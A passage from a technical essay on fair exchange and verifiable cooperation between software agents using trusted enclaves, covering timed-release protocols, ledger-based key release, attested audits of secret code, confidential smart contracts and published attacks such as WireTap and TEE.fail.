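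The argument that removes messages one at a time therefore applies again. Column stops in every second step, and each time the limit on the waiting time returns to Δ(100). Because the limit does not accumulate from step to step, the argument continues until no messages are left, so general fairness is impossible.

With two clocks, the limit on the honest party's wait can double each time the argument removes a message, so after ten removals it may be 1,024 times as long. After enough removals the wait is no longer polynomial, and the argument fails before it reaches the empty protocol. The halving protocol uses the same doubling in reverse.

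A coin toss is easier because a party that misses the result can replace it with a coin of its own. Without a clock, that replacement creates a bias. If Column sees the coin first and stops whenever it shows 0, Row tosses again and ends up with 1 three quarters of the time. One clocked enclave prevents this. If Row has the enclave, the protocol takes four rounds:

1. In rounds 1 and 2, Row's enclave sets up an encrypted channel with Column.
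2. In round 3, the enclave tosses a coin and sends the result to Column. Row's host carries the message but can't read it.
3. If nothing arrives by the end of round 3, Column tosses its own coin and uses that.
4. In round 4, the enclave shows Row the result.

Row's host can block the message in round 3, but it has to decide whether to do so before it knows the result. The clock stops the host from making the enclave begin round 4 early. Column can't influence the coin either, because the enclave shows the coin to Row whatever Column does. The security proof requires a common reference string, as does the proof for the protocol in which several parties share one processor.

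Agents could use such a coin for the game in which one player fights and the other relinquishes. They would need to agree beforehand that the result is binding, since a fair toss doesn't make the loser relinquish.

### A cheat who knows the schedule

Δ-fairness limits how long the honest party waits, but a cheating party can still be certain of getting the result first. Choudhuri and colleagues object that the cheating party also controls how long that wait is, and it could be minutes or hours. Bayreuther, Berger and colleagues (*Hidden ∆-fairness*, 2024) add that the cheating party can work out in advance when stopping is most profitable.

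In one example, two traders compare secret analyses of the stock market and act only if the analyses agree. They use the halving protocol with a starting delay of 1,024 rounds, and the market closes at round 20. If Column stops in turn 5, the results arrive in rounds 32 and 64, too late for both traders. If Column stops in turn 7, they arrive in rounds 8 and 16, and both can trade. But if Column stops in turn 6, it gets the result in round 16 and Row gets it in round 32, so only Column can trade. Column can work this out from the public schedule before the protocol starts.

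Bayreuther and colleagues hide the schedule inside the enclaves:

1. Each enclave draws a random starting delay, a random reduction factor and a random bit.
2. The enclaves exchange these values over an encrypted channel and combine the two bits into a shared coin. Neither host can see any of this.
3. The coin selects one enclave. Both enclaves use the selected one's delay and factor, and that enclave also gets a head start of one reduction.
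4. The enclaves exchange acknowledgements as before, dividing the delay by the hidden factor each time.

In their worked example, the starting delay is 64 rounds and the factor is 4. Column accepts two acknowledgements from Row but sends only one:

| Enclave with the head start | Column's delay | Row's delay |
|---|---|---|
| Column's | 64 → 16 → 4 → 1 | 64 → 16 |
| Row's | 64 → 16 → 4 | 64 → 16 → 4 |

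If Column's enclave has the head start, Column waits 1 round and Row waits 16. If Row's enclave has it, both wait 4 rounds and Column gains nothing by stopping. An agent that cheats therefore has a one-half chance of learning the result first, and it doesn't know which enclave has the head start or how much delay remains.

But an unlucky honest party may wait much longer than under the original protocol. In the example, the gap is a factor of 16, compared with 2 for simple halving. In general, it is the square of the hidden factor, which can be as large as λ. A cheat can also stop before round 5, when the honest party's enclave hasn't properly started, and leave that party with no result. The cheat's own delay is then so long that it gets nothing useful either.

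Bayreuther and colleagues put the chance of stopping at exactly the right moment at one divided by the number of rounds. They suggest aiming for about 1 in 1,000, which they achieve by setting λ to 2,048. With a network delay of 10 milliseconds, they estimate that releasing the result takes around 10 seconds. Processing an acknowledgement in SGX took 0.3 milliseconds, so the network accounts for nearly all of the release time.

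Those figures fit a run of roughly 1,000 rounds, but the rule for setting the delay usually produces shorter runs. It draws the starting delay between 2¹⁰²⁴ and 2²⁰⁴⁸ rounds and the factor between 2 and 2,048. With mid-range values of 2¹⁵³⁶ and 1,025, the delay runs out after about 150 rounds. A guess would then succeed about once in 150 attempts, or once in 300 if the cheat also needs the head start.

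### Posting the key to a public ledger

Choudhuri and colleagues avoid the delay altogether. They use a public ledger, a record to which anyone can add an entry and from which nobody can remove one. A blockchain can serve as the ledger, and so can the public logs in which web certificate authorities record the certificates they issue. Whoever posts an entry gets a proof of posting that others can check. Their protocol makes that proof necessary for reading the result:

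1. Each owner gives its enclave a random share of an encryption key and a random share of a release token. The enclaves exchange these shares over an encrypted channel.
2. The owners run a separate cryptographic protocol outside the enclaves. It gives both of them the result, encrypted under the combined key, which neither owner knows.
3. Once both have the encrypted result, the owners send each other their shares of the token.
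4. Either owner posts the complete token on the ledger during an agreed period and gets a proof of posting.
5. An enclave decrypts the result only if its host supplies the token and the proof.

Column can't get the result without making the token and the proof public. Row can then copy them from the ledger and give them to its own enclave. This gives complete fairness for any computation. The enclaves don't need clocks because the ledger numbers its entries.

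The random token prevents a cheating agent from stopping early. If everyone knew the token from the start, Column could stop as soon as it had the encrypted result, before Row had received a copy, and then post the token. Row could read the token but would have nothing to decrypt. The agreed period prevents Column from waiting to post the token until Row has stopped watching the ledger.

Choudhuri and colleagues built a version with SGX and Bitcoin's test network. Decryption in the enclave averaged about 0.04 seconds over 500 runs. Posting to the ledger takes longer, because the enclave accepts a proof of posting only after the network has produced six consecutive blocks. If both parties are honest, they can skip the ledger by exchanging shares of a second key directly. If one of them stops partway, the other can still use the ledger.

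Bitcoin's proofs are expensive but not impossible to forge. A cheating agent with enough computing power could produce six blocks in private and decrypt the result without publishing the token. Choudhuri and colleagues estimated the lost mining income at about $28,000 per block in July 2017, or $168,000 for six. Two agents negotiating over millions of dollars would need a stronger ledger, such as one whose operators sign each entry, or a trusted clock in the enclave to limit the time available for forgery.

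The joint computation takes place outside the enclaves, so a broken enclave removes the guarantee of fairness but doesn't expose the parties' inputs. This computation has to be correct as well as private. According to Bayreuther and colleagues, Paul and Shrivastava later showed that the protocol isn't fair without guaranteed correctness. For example, if a cheat can give Row a faulty encrypted result while keeping a good one, posting the token helps only the cheat. Paul and Shrivastava also designed a protocol that resists their attack, though it still needs a ledger and an enclave for every party.

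### Ledgers with fewer enclaves or repeated use

A ledger also helps when only one party has an enclave, the case in which a clock isn't enough. *How to Design Fair Protocols in the Multi-Blockchain Setting* (Gaddam, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2023) describes a simple method. If Row has the enclave, the enclave computes the result and encrypts a copy with Column's public key. It releases the result to Row only after Row posts the encrypted copy on the ledger and gives the enclave proof of the posting. By then, Column can read and decrypt that copy. Row can keep both of them from getting the result, but it can't get the result alone.

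The parties need a ledger they both trust. Two companies may prefer a private blockchain to a public one, but a company outside the group running it may be unable to read it or may doubt its proofs. Gaddam and colleagues show that a larger group does not need one common ledger. If up to t parties may cheat, it is enough for t parties to have enclaves and for each of those t to share some ledger with each other party.

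Their method builds on a tool from *Synchronizable Exchange* (Kumaresan, Raghuraman and Sealfon, 2020). Two parties load their inputs into the tool in advance. Either can later trigger it by supplying suitable evidence, and both then receive the output. In a larger group, each trigger can require the outputs of earlier ones, so nobody can collect the last piece of a result without helping the others collect theirs.

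Two parties can load the tool once and reuse it in any number of these group computations, even when the other participants change. Gaddam and colleagues implement it with enclaves and a ledger, and their protocols use the ledger only if someone behaves dishonestly. Agents that often deal with each other could therefore set up the hardware once and pay for ledger entries only after a dispute.

### Which processors have a clock the host can't change?

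The halving protocol requires Row to trust the clock on Column's machine. If Column's host can make that clock run 100 times too fast, a result due in round 1,000 comes out in round 10. A slow clock doesn't harm Row, because it only delays Column's result.

Intel and AMD processors have a time stamp counter, which increases at a fixed rate and can therefore measure elapsed time. How well they protect it depends on the type of enclave:

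| Enclave type | Can the host change the time? |
|---|---|
| Intel SGX | Yes, through the operating system |
| Intel TDX | No; the processor detects the change and reports an error |
| AMD SEV-SNP | Not after launch, if the Secure TSC option is on |

SGX once had a trusted time service. *SvTPM* (2019) describes it as a timer in a separate management chip that counted in whole seconds. Choudhuri and colleagues wrote code for trusted time in 2017 but left it out of their measurements because the service wasn't active. Later SGX processors let an enclave read the time stamp counter, but *TriHaRd* (2025) explains that the operating system can still change the counter's value.

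Newer enclaves that protect a whole virtual machine keep time more securely. *An Open-source Implementation and Security Analysis of Triad's TEE Trusted Time Protocol* (2025) reports that both TDX and SEV-SNP can protect their time source from a malicious hypervisor, though researchers are still investigating how to attack these larger enclaves.

On AMD's processors, the protection is optional. Without it, a malicious hypervisor can make time appear to run backwards or absurdly fast, as Dadhania (2023) explains in *Secure TSC for AMD SEV-SNP guests*. With it on, the hypervisor can't change the clock's settings once the virtual machine has started, according to Dadhania (2024) in *Add Secure TSC support for SNP guests*. Example commands for QEMU, a program that launches virtual machines, show the host switching the option on at launch. An agent's measured code should therefore check the setting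 and refuse to continue if it is off.

Agents in SGX enclaves can instead get the time from outside. Bayreuther and colleagues suggest using signed messages from a time-stamping server. The host can delay these messages but can't obtain one stamped with a future time, which is enough for the halving protocol. The enclaves should use the later of the two starting times their hosts supply, because otherwise a cheating host could use an old message to make the delay seem nearly over. Both sides then have to trust the server.

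### Releasing two moves

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the result that both owners want is a pair of signed moves. Suppose the owners must file these moves somewhere by a deadline, and a missing move counts as defection. If Column stops partway, it gets 5 if only Column has the moves in time, 3 if both owners have them, and 1 if neither does. Let x be the chance that only Column has them in time, and z the chance that neither does. Column's average is then

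5x + 3(1 − x − z) + z = 3 + 2x − 2z

Column benefits from stopping only if x is greater than z, that is, if Column is more likely to stop at exactly the right moment than too early. If the schedule is public, Column can make x equal to 1. If the schedule is hidden and a run lasts about 150 rounds, a random stop will nearly always come too early, so Column loses by trying.

Agents that can choose the deadline themselves have a simpler solution. If the starting delay is 1,024 rounds and the filing deadline is round 1,024 or later, each owner has both moves in time no matter when the other stops. Both x and z are then zero, and Column gains nothing by stopping. Acknowledgements only make the release faster. This solution doesn't help the stock traders, because they can't postpone the closing of the market.

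The agents can also sign a single document that says both will cooperate, so that neither owner can file one agent's move without the other's. Column may still get the document before Row does and have some time to use that information. If the filing deadline falls in that gap, Column can also decide alone whether the deal goes ahead.

### Swapping two assets

A swap needs more care because a signed payment order is worthless if the payer's account is empty when the order is filed. Suppose Row is exchanging a digital asset for one of Column's, and the halving protocol releases Row's payment order to Column in round 16 and Column's order to Row in round 32. Column can file Row's order and then empty its own account before round 32. Row still receives Column's order, which is all the protocol guarantees, but can't collect the asset.

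The owners should therefore first move both assets into accounts that only the enclaves' keys control. Each enclave must not sign any other payment from its account until the swap completes or expires. If both assets are on the same ledger, the enclaves can put the two payments into one transaction, which executes either in full or not at all, so they need neither a clock nor a release token.

If the assets are on different ledgers, the enclaves can encrypt both payment orders and use Choudhuri and colleagues' method to release them. Posting the token makes both orders available, and each owner files the one that pays them. If nobody posts the token in time, the enclaves return the assets. Before returning an asset, an enclave has to check every ledger entry from the agreed period. Otherwise, its host could leave out the entry containing the token, claim a refund, and still collect the other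 side's payment.

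## Can an agent check a program it is not allowed to read?

Two agents can complete a deal only if each accepts the other's program, but some owners won't reveal their agents' code. A seller's agent may contain the lowest price the seller will accept, and a trading firm's agent may contain the strategy the firm profits from. If Row hides its program, Column sees only a measurement it doesn't recognize. A proof-based agent would then defect, and both sides would get 1 instead of 3.

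Column can check the secret code without reading it if a program that both sides trust reads the code and reports to Column only whether it meets an agreed condition.

### A public checker for a secret program

*Attestable Audit* describes a design of this kind. Applied to Row and Column, it works like this:

1. Row and Column agree on a checking program and its settings. Both can read the checker and calculate its measurement.
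2. Row's host starts the checker in an enclave and loads the secret source code, along with the settings for building it.
3. The checker hashes the code, runs the agreed checks and reaches a verdict. The processor signs a certificate that contains the source hash, a hash of the build settings, the checker's settings and the verdict.
4. A second enclave runs a public build program. It compiles the same source and certifies the measurement of the finished file.
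5. Row runs the finished program in an enclave, and Column asks it for a quote.
6. Column verifies the quote and both certificates. It confirms that the certificates contain the same source hash and build settings, and that the certified measurement matches the one in the quote.

The last step stops Row from submitting a harmless program to the checker and then running a different one. Column learns the verdict and a few hashes but never sees the source code or the compiled file. The prototype ran Bandit, a tool that scans Python code for security flaws, inside an SGX enclave.

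Whether a program cooperates depends on its opponent, so a verdict about cooperation must cover a pair of programs. The checker needs both Row's and Column's programs, and the certificate should contain a hash of each. If both programs are secret, each owner can load their own into the same checker.

The security the enclave must provide depends on who hosts the checker. If Column hosts it, Row has to rely on the enclave to keep Row's code secret from Column. If Row hosts it, Row already knows the code, so the enclave only has to prevent Row from changing the verdict. An enclave whose contents Row can see but not alter is enough, provided the processor's attestation key stays secret from Row. *Sealed-Glass Proofs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) proposed using such transparent enclaves to prove and sell knowledge.

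Zero-knowledge proofs can do a similar job without trusted hardware. They convince a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Trail of Bits' *Reinventing Vulnerability Disclosure using Zero-knowledge Proofs* (2020) proposes using them to show a company that an attack on its software works. In *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (2023), the owner of a hidden set of rules commits to them and later proves that each result follows from them, whatever computer runs them. Because these proofs are slow to produce for large programs, some systems combine them with trusted hardware. In *zk-agreements* (Liu and Green, 2025), an enclave evaluates a confidential contract, and a zero-knowledge proof then releases the money on Ethereum. The computing charge is about 17 times that of a simple payment.

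### What can the checker decide?

Rice's theorem shows that no single method can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has a given behavioural property, if some programs have that property and others lack it. "Cooperates with Column" is one such property. For example, a program that runs a long calculation before cooperating cooperates only if the calculation finishes, which no general method can determine in advance. A reliable checker must therefore return "not shown" for some programs that would cooperate, and Column should treat that result as a "no".

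The theorem doesn't cover questions about a program's text, such as whether it contains a network call. It also doesn't apply if the agents use a restricted language in which every program halts and has a limited number of possible inputs, because the checker could in principle try them all. For other programs, the checker can use several methods, and a "yes" has a different meaning for each:

| Method | What a "yes" establishes | What it can miss |
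|---|---|---|
| Structural rule | The code has the required form | Bad decisions that the rule allows |
| Tests | No failure on the inputs tried | Failures on other inputs |
| Supplied proof | A theorem, under stated assumptions | Whatever the theorem leaves out |
| Review by an AI model | The model found no violation | Faults the model overlooked |

Supplied proofs suit DupocBot best. Row's owner can write a proof that the secret program cooperates with Column's and load it privately, so that only its hash appears in the certificate. Once the checker has verified the proof, Column could cooperate without ever seeing Row's program.

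Tests are easier to prepare but easier to cheat if Row knows the inputs beforehand. Random inputs are better, provided the checker runs enough tests. A program that defects on 1% of inputs passes 100 random tests about 37% of the time, but passes 1,000 only about once in 23,000 attempts. A program that defects only when it recognises Column's name could pass every test that leaves out that name.

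*Attestable Audit* also warns that a developer can run many audits and disclose only the favourable ones. Row would need fewer than three attempts on average to get that program through 100 random tests. Column can prevent this by choosing the settings itself and supplying the random seed after Row has fixed the source hash.

For requirements that are hard to state as rules, *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (2025) suggests having a public AI model read the private code during attestation and check it against the user's concerns. The paper calls the result a "soft guarantee".

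### Containing a program instead of understanding it

Sometimes Column only needs to know that Row's program can't leak Column's data, which is much easier to check than what the program will decide. *Confidential Attestation* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a drug company that wants to search a hospital's records for trial candidates. The company won't reveal its search program, and the hospital won't reveal its records.

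Their solution uses a small public loader that checks the secret program and then runs it:

1. The company compiles its program with a modified compiler. The compiler inserts a safety check at every instruction that could write data outside the enclave, and it lists the places in the program that indirect jumps may lead to.
2. Both sides verify the loader's quote, and the company sends it the compiled program.
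3. The loader reads through the machine code and confirms that every safety check is in place and that no jump can skip one.
4. The hospital supplies its records, and the program runs.
5. The loader encrypts the result and limits its size. The hospital can insist on a single one-bit answer that says whether there are any suitable patients.

The loader rejects programs with missing checks, so nobody has to trust the compiler. Both sides do have to trust under 2,000 lines of code, plus some libraries. In traditional formal verification, by comparison, a proof can be 1,000 times as long as the program.

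The safety checks slow the program down. Liu and colleagues measured the cost with and without protection against some side channels, which are indirect leaks through things like timing and memory use:

| | Basic checks | With side-channel protection |
|---|---|---|
| Average slowdown | About 10% | About 20% |
| Neural network benchmark | 20% | 23% |
| Worst result in the same benchmark suite | 25% | 40% |

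The side-channel protection stops the program if the operating system interrupts it suspiciously often, so it doesn't help against attacks that need no interruptions. The loader also doesn't check whether the program computes the right answer, so an agent whose code is secret could pass all the loader's checks and still defect.

*AGORA* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) extends this approach to a wider range of rules. Untrusted software produces claims about what each instruction does, and a small trusted validator checks them. For one rule about keeping a program within its own memory, this reduced the rule-specific trusted code by 72% compared with an earlier tool. AGORA leaves the hardest logical problems to outsiders, who earn a bounty for finding a violation. This works only if enough honest and capable people look for violations. The outsiders also receive logical formulas derived from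 the program, and an owner with a valuable secret may not want to share those formulas.

Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) showed in *Double Blind Evals* how hard it can be to follow such rules with real software. They ran Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a proprietary Google model, on secret safety questions inside an enclave. In their design, each side can hide parts of its code if those parts call only approved functions that can't send data out. Both sides approve the rest before anything runs. They cite an NVIDIA figure that puts the computing overhead below 5%.

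But some of the code remained neither inspected nor restricted, because rewriting the model's software to use only open-source components would have taken too much work. The outside evaluators knew this and accepted it. Google also ran the cloud service, and its own systems signed and verified the attestation report, so the evaluators were relying partly on the company that the enclave was supposed to protect their questions from. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review were a bigger obstacle than computing costs.

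### When the loaded program impersonates the loader

A loader for secret programs can also put the owners' secrets at risk. Suppose Column hosts a confidential virtual machine that contains a public loader, and Row wants to upload its agent. The launch measurement covers the loader and doesn't change when the loader starts another program. Column could therefore first load a rogue program that replaces the loader and imitates the upload service. If the rogue program can request quotes, it can show Row the expected measurement and collect Row's secret.

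There are three main ways to prevent this:

- **Name the owner in the measured image.** The image contains Row's public key, and the loader accepts only programs signed with the matching private key. Each owner then needs a separate image with its own measurement.
- **Record what the loader loads.** Before starting a program, the loader adds the program's hash to a hardware register that appears in later quotes. Software can add to the register but can't reset it, so Row can see whether the machine is still empty.
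- **Confine the program.** The loader runs it in a sandbox that can't request quotes or open network services. AMD's hardware can enforce this by dividing a virtual machine into privilege levels. A software sandbox works on more machines but gives weaker protection.

### What a "yes" or "no" gives away

Suppose Row is selling something, and its secret program contains the lowest price it will accept, a whole number from 1 to 1,024. If Column knows the rest of the program, it may not need to ask the checker anything. It can hash all 1,024 possible versions of the source code and see which hash matches the one in the certificate.

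*Attestable Audit* assumes that secret code is too unpredictable to guess this way. Row can ensure this with a long random number in the source, as when agents publish hashes before their quotes. Here the number must also end up in the compiled program, or Column could build all 1,024 versions and compare their measurements instead.

The verdicts themselves can reveal the price too. Suppose Column may ask whether the program would accept a particular offer, and the secret price is 700. By halving the range each time, Column finds it in ten questions:

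| Question | Would it accept this offer? | Verdict | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | No | 513–1,024 |
| 2 | 768 | Yes | 513–768 |
| 3 | 640 | No | 641–768 |
| 4 | 704 | Yes | 641–704 |
| 5 | 672 | No | 673–704 |
| 6 | 688 | No | 689–704 |
| 7 | 696 | No | 697–704 |
| 8 | 700 | Yes | 697–700 |
| 9 | 698 | No | 699–700 |
| 10 | 699 | No | 700 |

With n yes-or-no questions, Column can distinguish at most 2ⁿ cases. If the checker stops after three questions, Column knows Row would accept 768, but the lowest acceptable price could be any of 128 numbers.

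The limit works only if Column can't reset it. If Column hosts the checker, it can start four copies and ask each one three questions, for twelve in total, which is more than enough. Row can prevent this by hosting the checker itself. The limit should also apply to the total number of questions about the program, whoever asks them, because Column could return under another name. A troublemaker could then use up the questions before a real customer arrives, unless there is a fee for each question.

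Row should also refuse questions that depend on its secrets. If Column asks whether the program would accept 512, the answer rules out half the possible prices, which gives Column one bit of information. If Column asks about a safety rule that 99% of programs satisfy, the answer gives it only 0.08 bits on average. A checker's response time can also leak information, so the checker should send every answer at a fixed time and in a message of fixed length. To prevent such leaks, Liu and colleagues' loader can pad its messages and space them evenly.

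### An agent that reads and forgets

A fixed list of questions may not cover everything Column cares about. Column could instead send its own agent into the enclave to read Row's program, on condition that the agent forgets what it read if there is no deal. *Conditional Recall* uses the imaginary pill described earlier to analyze how this ability changes games.

Game theorists represent what a player knows with information sets, which are groups of situations that the player can't tell apart. Taking the pill merges some of these sets, so that, for example, a buyer who knew whether an invention was good or bad can no longer tell. The pill doesn't change the payoffs, and the player can't recover what it has forgotten.

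The pill lets a buyer inspect information before deciding whether to buy it. The buyer puts the money in escrow and examines the information, then either lets the payment go through or takes the pill and gets a refund. This resembles the sale of an invention inside a shared enclave, except that the seller can also take the pill after the sale, so that it can't sell the same information again.

Forgetting can also replace a promise. In one example, a shop meets the same customer on two days and sells one item a day. The customer values the item at some amount between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the shop doesn't know which. A shop that remembers the first day charges 0.3, then 0.6 if the customer bought the item and 0.3 if not. Customers anticipate the increase, so those who value the item at less than 0.6 wait until the second day. A shop that forgets charges 0.5 on both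 days:

| Customer's value | Share of customers | Total paid if the shop remembers | Total paid if it forgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 30% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 20% | 0.3 | 0 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 10% | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Above 0.6 | 40% | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| **Average** | | **0.45** | **0.50** |

The shop earns 11% more by forgetting, but its customers lose more than it gains. Their average benefit (the value of what they buy minus what they pay) falls from 0.325 to 0.25.

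In another example, a buyer and a carpet seller bargain over a rug worth $12,000 to the buyer and $2,000 to the seller. The seller asks for $10,000 and the buyer offers $4,000. Either might be too stubborn ever to give in, so each waits for the other to do it. If only the buyer has the pill, there is an equilibrium in which the buyer keeps forgetting how long they have been bargaining and the seller gives in at once. This removes the delay, but the buyer gets $8,000 of the $10,000 gain. Forgetting can therefore give one side the same advantage as committing first.

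Sometimes forgetting works only if a whole group does it. In a third example, a gang kills business owners who offer it too little money, so that later victims will fear it and pay more. A single owner who forgets the earlier killings gains nothing, because the gang still wants to frighten the others. If all the owners forget and the gang sees them do it, the gang can no longer benefit from its reputation, so there is an equilibrium in which owners offer little and the gang accepts.

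An enclave can only approximate the pill. Column's agent might use its answer to leak what it learned. If it replies with one of 1,024 possible prices, for instance, it can pass ten bits to its owner, so the enclave has to limit the agent's output. The measured code must also never save the secret to disk, or the host could restore the saved state after the agent has supposedly forgotten the secret.

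It is harder for an ordinary computer to prove that it has erased something. In a proof of secure erasure, a device tries to prove to a verifier that it has wiped its memory. Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024) explain in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* that a device can defeat these protocols if another computer produces the proof for it. Most earlier designs therefore assume that the device has no outside help, but Bursuc and colleagues designed three that are secure without this assumption. But proving that one device is empty doesn't rule out a copy made earlier and stored somewhere else. An enclave can rule that out if its measured code prevents the secret from leaving.

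Row could also make access to its secret depend on what Column's program will do with it. *Programmable Privacy* calls information "programmably private" if an intended use of it can be checked and refused. The essay compares this to program equilibrium, because each side's commitment takes the other's as input. Checking in advance requires analysing every program that will use the information, and then every program that uses their results. Checking during use avoids that analysis, but nobody can confirm the outcome until all the programs have run.

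## What does a blockchain add to an enclave?

A checker that lets Column ask at most three questions about Row's program must count them. If the count exists only in the enclave's saved state, the host can shut the enclave down after the third question, restart it from the state saved before the first, and let Column ask three more. The host can also hide messages from the enclave or stop it permanently. An attestation quote doesn't reveal any of this, because the enclave's measurement is the same every time.

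A blockchain can fill these gaps because no single host controls it. Many computers keep the same ledger and agree on each new entry, so events have one order that anyone can check. The ledger can record an enclave's latest state, so a host can no longer present an old state as the current one. It also holds assets that move only according to set rules, so a contract can keep or return a deposit regardless of what the depositor wants.

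On an ordinary blockchain, every computer repeats every calculation, so contracts run slowly and can't keep secrets. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) report in *Ekiden* that adding two numbers a million times in an Ethereum contract cost $26.55 in August 2017, about 100 million times the price on a rented server. Their system, Ekiden, runs the contracts in enclaves and uses the blockchain only to record the results.

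### One call to a confidential contract

A confidential smart contract is a blockchain program whose inputs and state stay encrypted outside an enclave. In Ekiden, compute nodes run the contracts in enclaves, while consensus nodes maintain the ledger and need no special hardware. A call from Row's agent goes like this:

1. Row gets the contract's public key from the ledger and encrypts its input with it.
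2. A compute node fetches the contract's code and latest encrypted state, and loads them into an enclave with Row's input.
3. The enclave proves to a committee of key managers which contract it is running, and they give it the decryption keys.
4. The enclave runs the contract and encrypts both the output and the new state. It attests to them together with hashes of the input and the old state.
5. Row confirms that it has the encrypted output, which it can't read yet.
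6. The compute node posts the new state and the attestation. The consensus nodes accept them only if the attestation is valid and the old state is still the latest on the ledger.
7. Once the enclave has proof that the ledger accepted the update, it sends Row the key to the output.

The last three steps prevent a host from choosing among results. In the earlier agreement, in which Row always cooperates and Column flips a coin, Column's host could keep rewinding its enclave and flipping again until the coin landed on "defect". Column would then get 5 every time and Row would get 0. In Ekiden, nobody can read a result until the ledger has accepted it, and by then the ledger rejects any update that starts from the earlier state.

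Step 5 deals with the reverse problem. If the ledger accepted the new state before Row had the encrypted output, the host could drop the output, and rerunning the contract from the new state might not reproduce it.

In step 7, the enclave relies on its host for news from the ledger. On a ledger like Bitcoin's, the enclave guards against forged blocks with a time limit. It accepts a proof containing n blocks only if the proof arrives within

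n × (usual time per block) × ε

where ε allows for slow periods. With n = 80 and ε = 1.6, an attacker with a quarter of the network's computing power would need about 2¹¹² hashes to forge a proof, and the enclave would reject an honest proof about once in 500,000 attempts. But 80 Bitcoin blocks take more than 13 hours, which is too slow for most negotiations.

Cheng and colleagues tested Ekiden on a faster ledger with four consensus nodes and one compute node. A token contract handled 600 times as many transactions as on Ethereum at a thousandth of the cost, and updates took about a second. A ledger with more consensus nodes would take longer to confirm each update.

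Ekiden implements a poker game that can continue after a player quits. In most cryptographic versions of poker, nobody can reconstruct the missing player's hand, so the game ends. Ekiden keeps the encrypted cards on the ledger, where another enclave can retrieve them.

### Keeping the keys

If only one enclave held a contract's keys, the contract would be lost when that machine failed. But every extra copy gives an attacker another target. Ekiden therefore divides each contract's long-term key among the members of the committee. If the committee has 100 members and is designed to tolerate ten compromised ones, any 11 can produce a short-term key, but ten can learn nothing about it.

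Compute nodes receive only short-term keys, which expire after a fixed period called an epoch. The committee also limits how many keys a machine can request in each epoch. A machine that leaks everything therefore exposes only some contracts, and not their older data.

This analysis assumes attackers can read a few enclaves but can't forge attestations. An attacker with a stolen attestation key could sign a false new state, and the ledger would accept it. Ekiden can require several compute nodes to attest to the same result, though its tests used only one.

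Adding operators makes results harder to falsify but secrets easier to leak. If ten operators all have to agree on a result, one honest operator can stop a false result, but any of the ten can leak a secret they all hold.

### Oasis Sapphire, Secret Network and Phala

Three platforms offer or have offered contracts of this kind to the public. All three restrict who can hold important keys, but they differ in how much one machine can reveal:

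| | Oasis Sapphire | Secret Network | Phala |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the enclaves | Approved validators | Validators | Hosts of TDX virtual machines |
| Who holds the master key | A committee of key managers | Every validator's enclave | A closed group of gatekeepers, on the original network |
| Who checks quotes | The validators, by consensus | The network, when a machine joins | A contract from another company, Automata |
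| What one broken machine exposes | Contracts whose keys it can request | Possibly every private transaction | The applications it runs |

Validators are the operators who agree on new blocks, usually with money at stake. Oasis says in *Oasis Unaffected by TEE Vulnerabilities* that operators who run Sapphire must have staked at least 5 million ROSE, the Oasis currency, and that key managers need approval by vote.

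Sapphire is the closest of the three to Ekiden, and several of Ekiden's designers worked at Oasis Labs. A policy on the ledger lists which enclaves can request keys and which can copy the master secret. According to Oasis' *Key Manager*, a minimum number of authorised keys must sign this policy, and the key manager's own code fixes both the number and the keys, so no single maintainer can change the list.

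Oasis also says that transactions use keys that change every epoch, and that erasing old keys protects past transactions even if an attacker breaks into an enclave. This doesn't protect the contracts' stored state, because a compromised compute node could still request the state keys of the contracts it runs.

Secret Network launched in 2020 and relies on one master secret, the consensus seed. Jean-Louis, Li and colleagues (2024), in *SGXonerated*, reviewed its code alongside that of Oasis, Phala and a fourth platform, and found several ways to defeat its privacy without attacking the processor:

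- **Old state:** Secret's enclaves didn't check whether the ledger had accepted a transaction. A host could run transactions privately, restore the earlier data and try again. The researchers used this to discover account balances and the amounts of transfers.
- **Storage requests:** A token transfer looked up the sender's balance and then the receiver's. The values were encrypted, but the host could see which records the enclave requested, so it could identify both parties.
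- **Updates:** Any enclave with the developers' signature could open the saved master secret. The developers could therefore have signed a program that printed it, a serious case of the problem with signer rules.

Secret has since added protection against replayed transactions and old data, but the second flaw remained when the paper came out. Oasis leaked the same information about its records, while Phala revealed only which 4 KB block of memory a program used. Oasis and Phala already protected contract state against rollback and required approval on the ledger before giving keys to new software.

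Physical attacks then exposed the risk of a shared master secret. In September 2025, researchers published WireTap, an attack that reads the traffic between a processor and its memory chips. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, reports that extracting an SGX signing key took less than 45 minutes and under $1,000 of equipment. The WireTap researchers used a forged quote to join Secret's test network and received its consensus seed. According to The Hacker News (2025), no patch exists, so the recommended protection is to keep servers in secure buildings.

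Secret now lets machines on Microsoft's Azure cloud join without individual approval, because Azure's signature shows where they are. Other machines must be whitelisted or approved by a vote. These rules keep strangers out, but they don't protect against a validator that already has the seed on a machine in its own building. After another attack in October, Secret Labs said that neither data nor funds were at risk.

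Phala (2025) responded to WireTap by shutting down its SGX machines and moving to Intel TDX and NVIDIA's protected graphics processors. It said its gatekeepers had kept the master key safe and described TDX as hardened against attacks on the memory connection. Four weeks later, in October, the TEE.fail attack forged TDX quotes in about 15 minutes with equipment of similar cost. Phala's cloud service still uses TDX.

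Oasis said that WireTap didn't affect it because Sapphire and its key managers use an older version of SGX with different memory encryption. But Oasis's service for running agents outside the blockchain requires TDX, according to its instructions. An agent and the contract it uses can therefore have different weaknesses.

### Checking a quote on the ledger

A smart contract can verify a quote, so that everyone relies on the same public check. On Ethereum, verifying an Intel quote takes 4 to 5 million units of gas, the unit used to charge for computation. An AWS Nitro quote takes about 63 million, and a simple payment takes 21,000. Agents can avoid paying for verification on every move by having the contract verify one quote and record the enclave's public key. The contract then only has to check an ordinary signature from the enclave on each move.

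A contract that checks only the certificate chain will accept a forged quote signed with a valid key. During the TEE.fail research, a forged quote containing nonsensical measurements passed Automata's on-chain check on a test network. A contract that compared the measurements with an allowlist would have rejected that quote, but someone with the signing key could just as easily have included the expected measurements.

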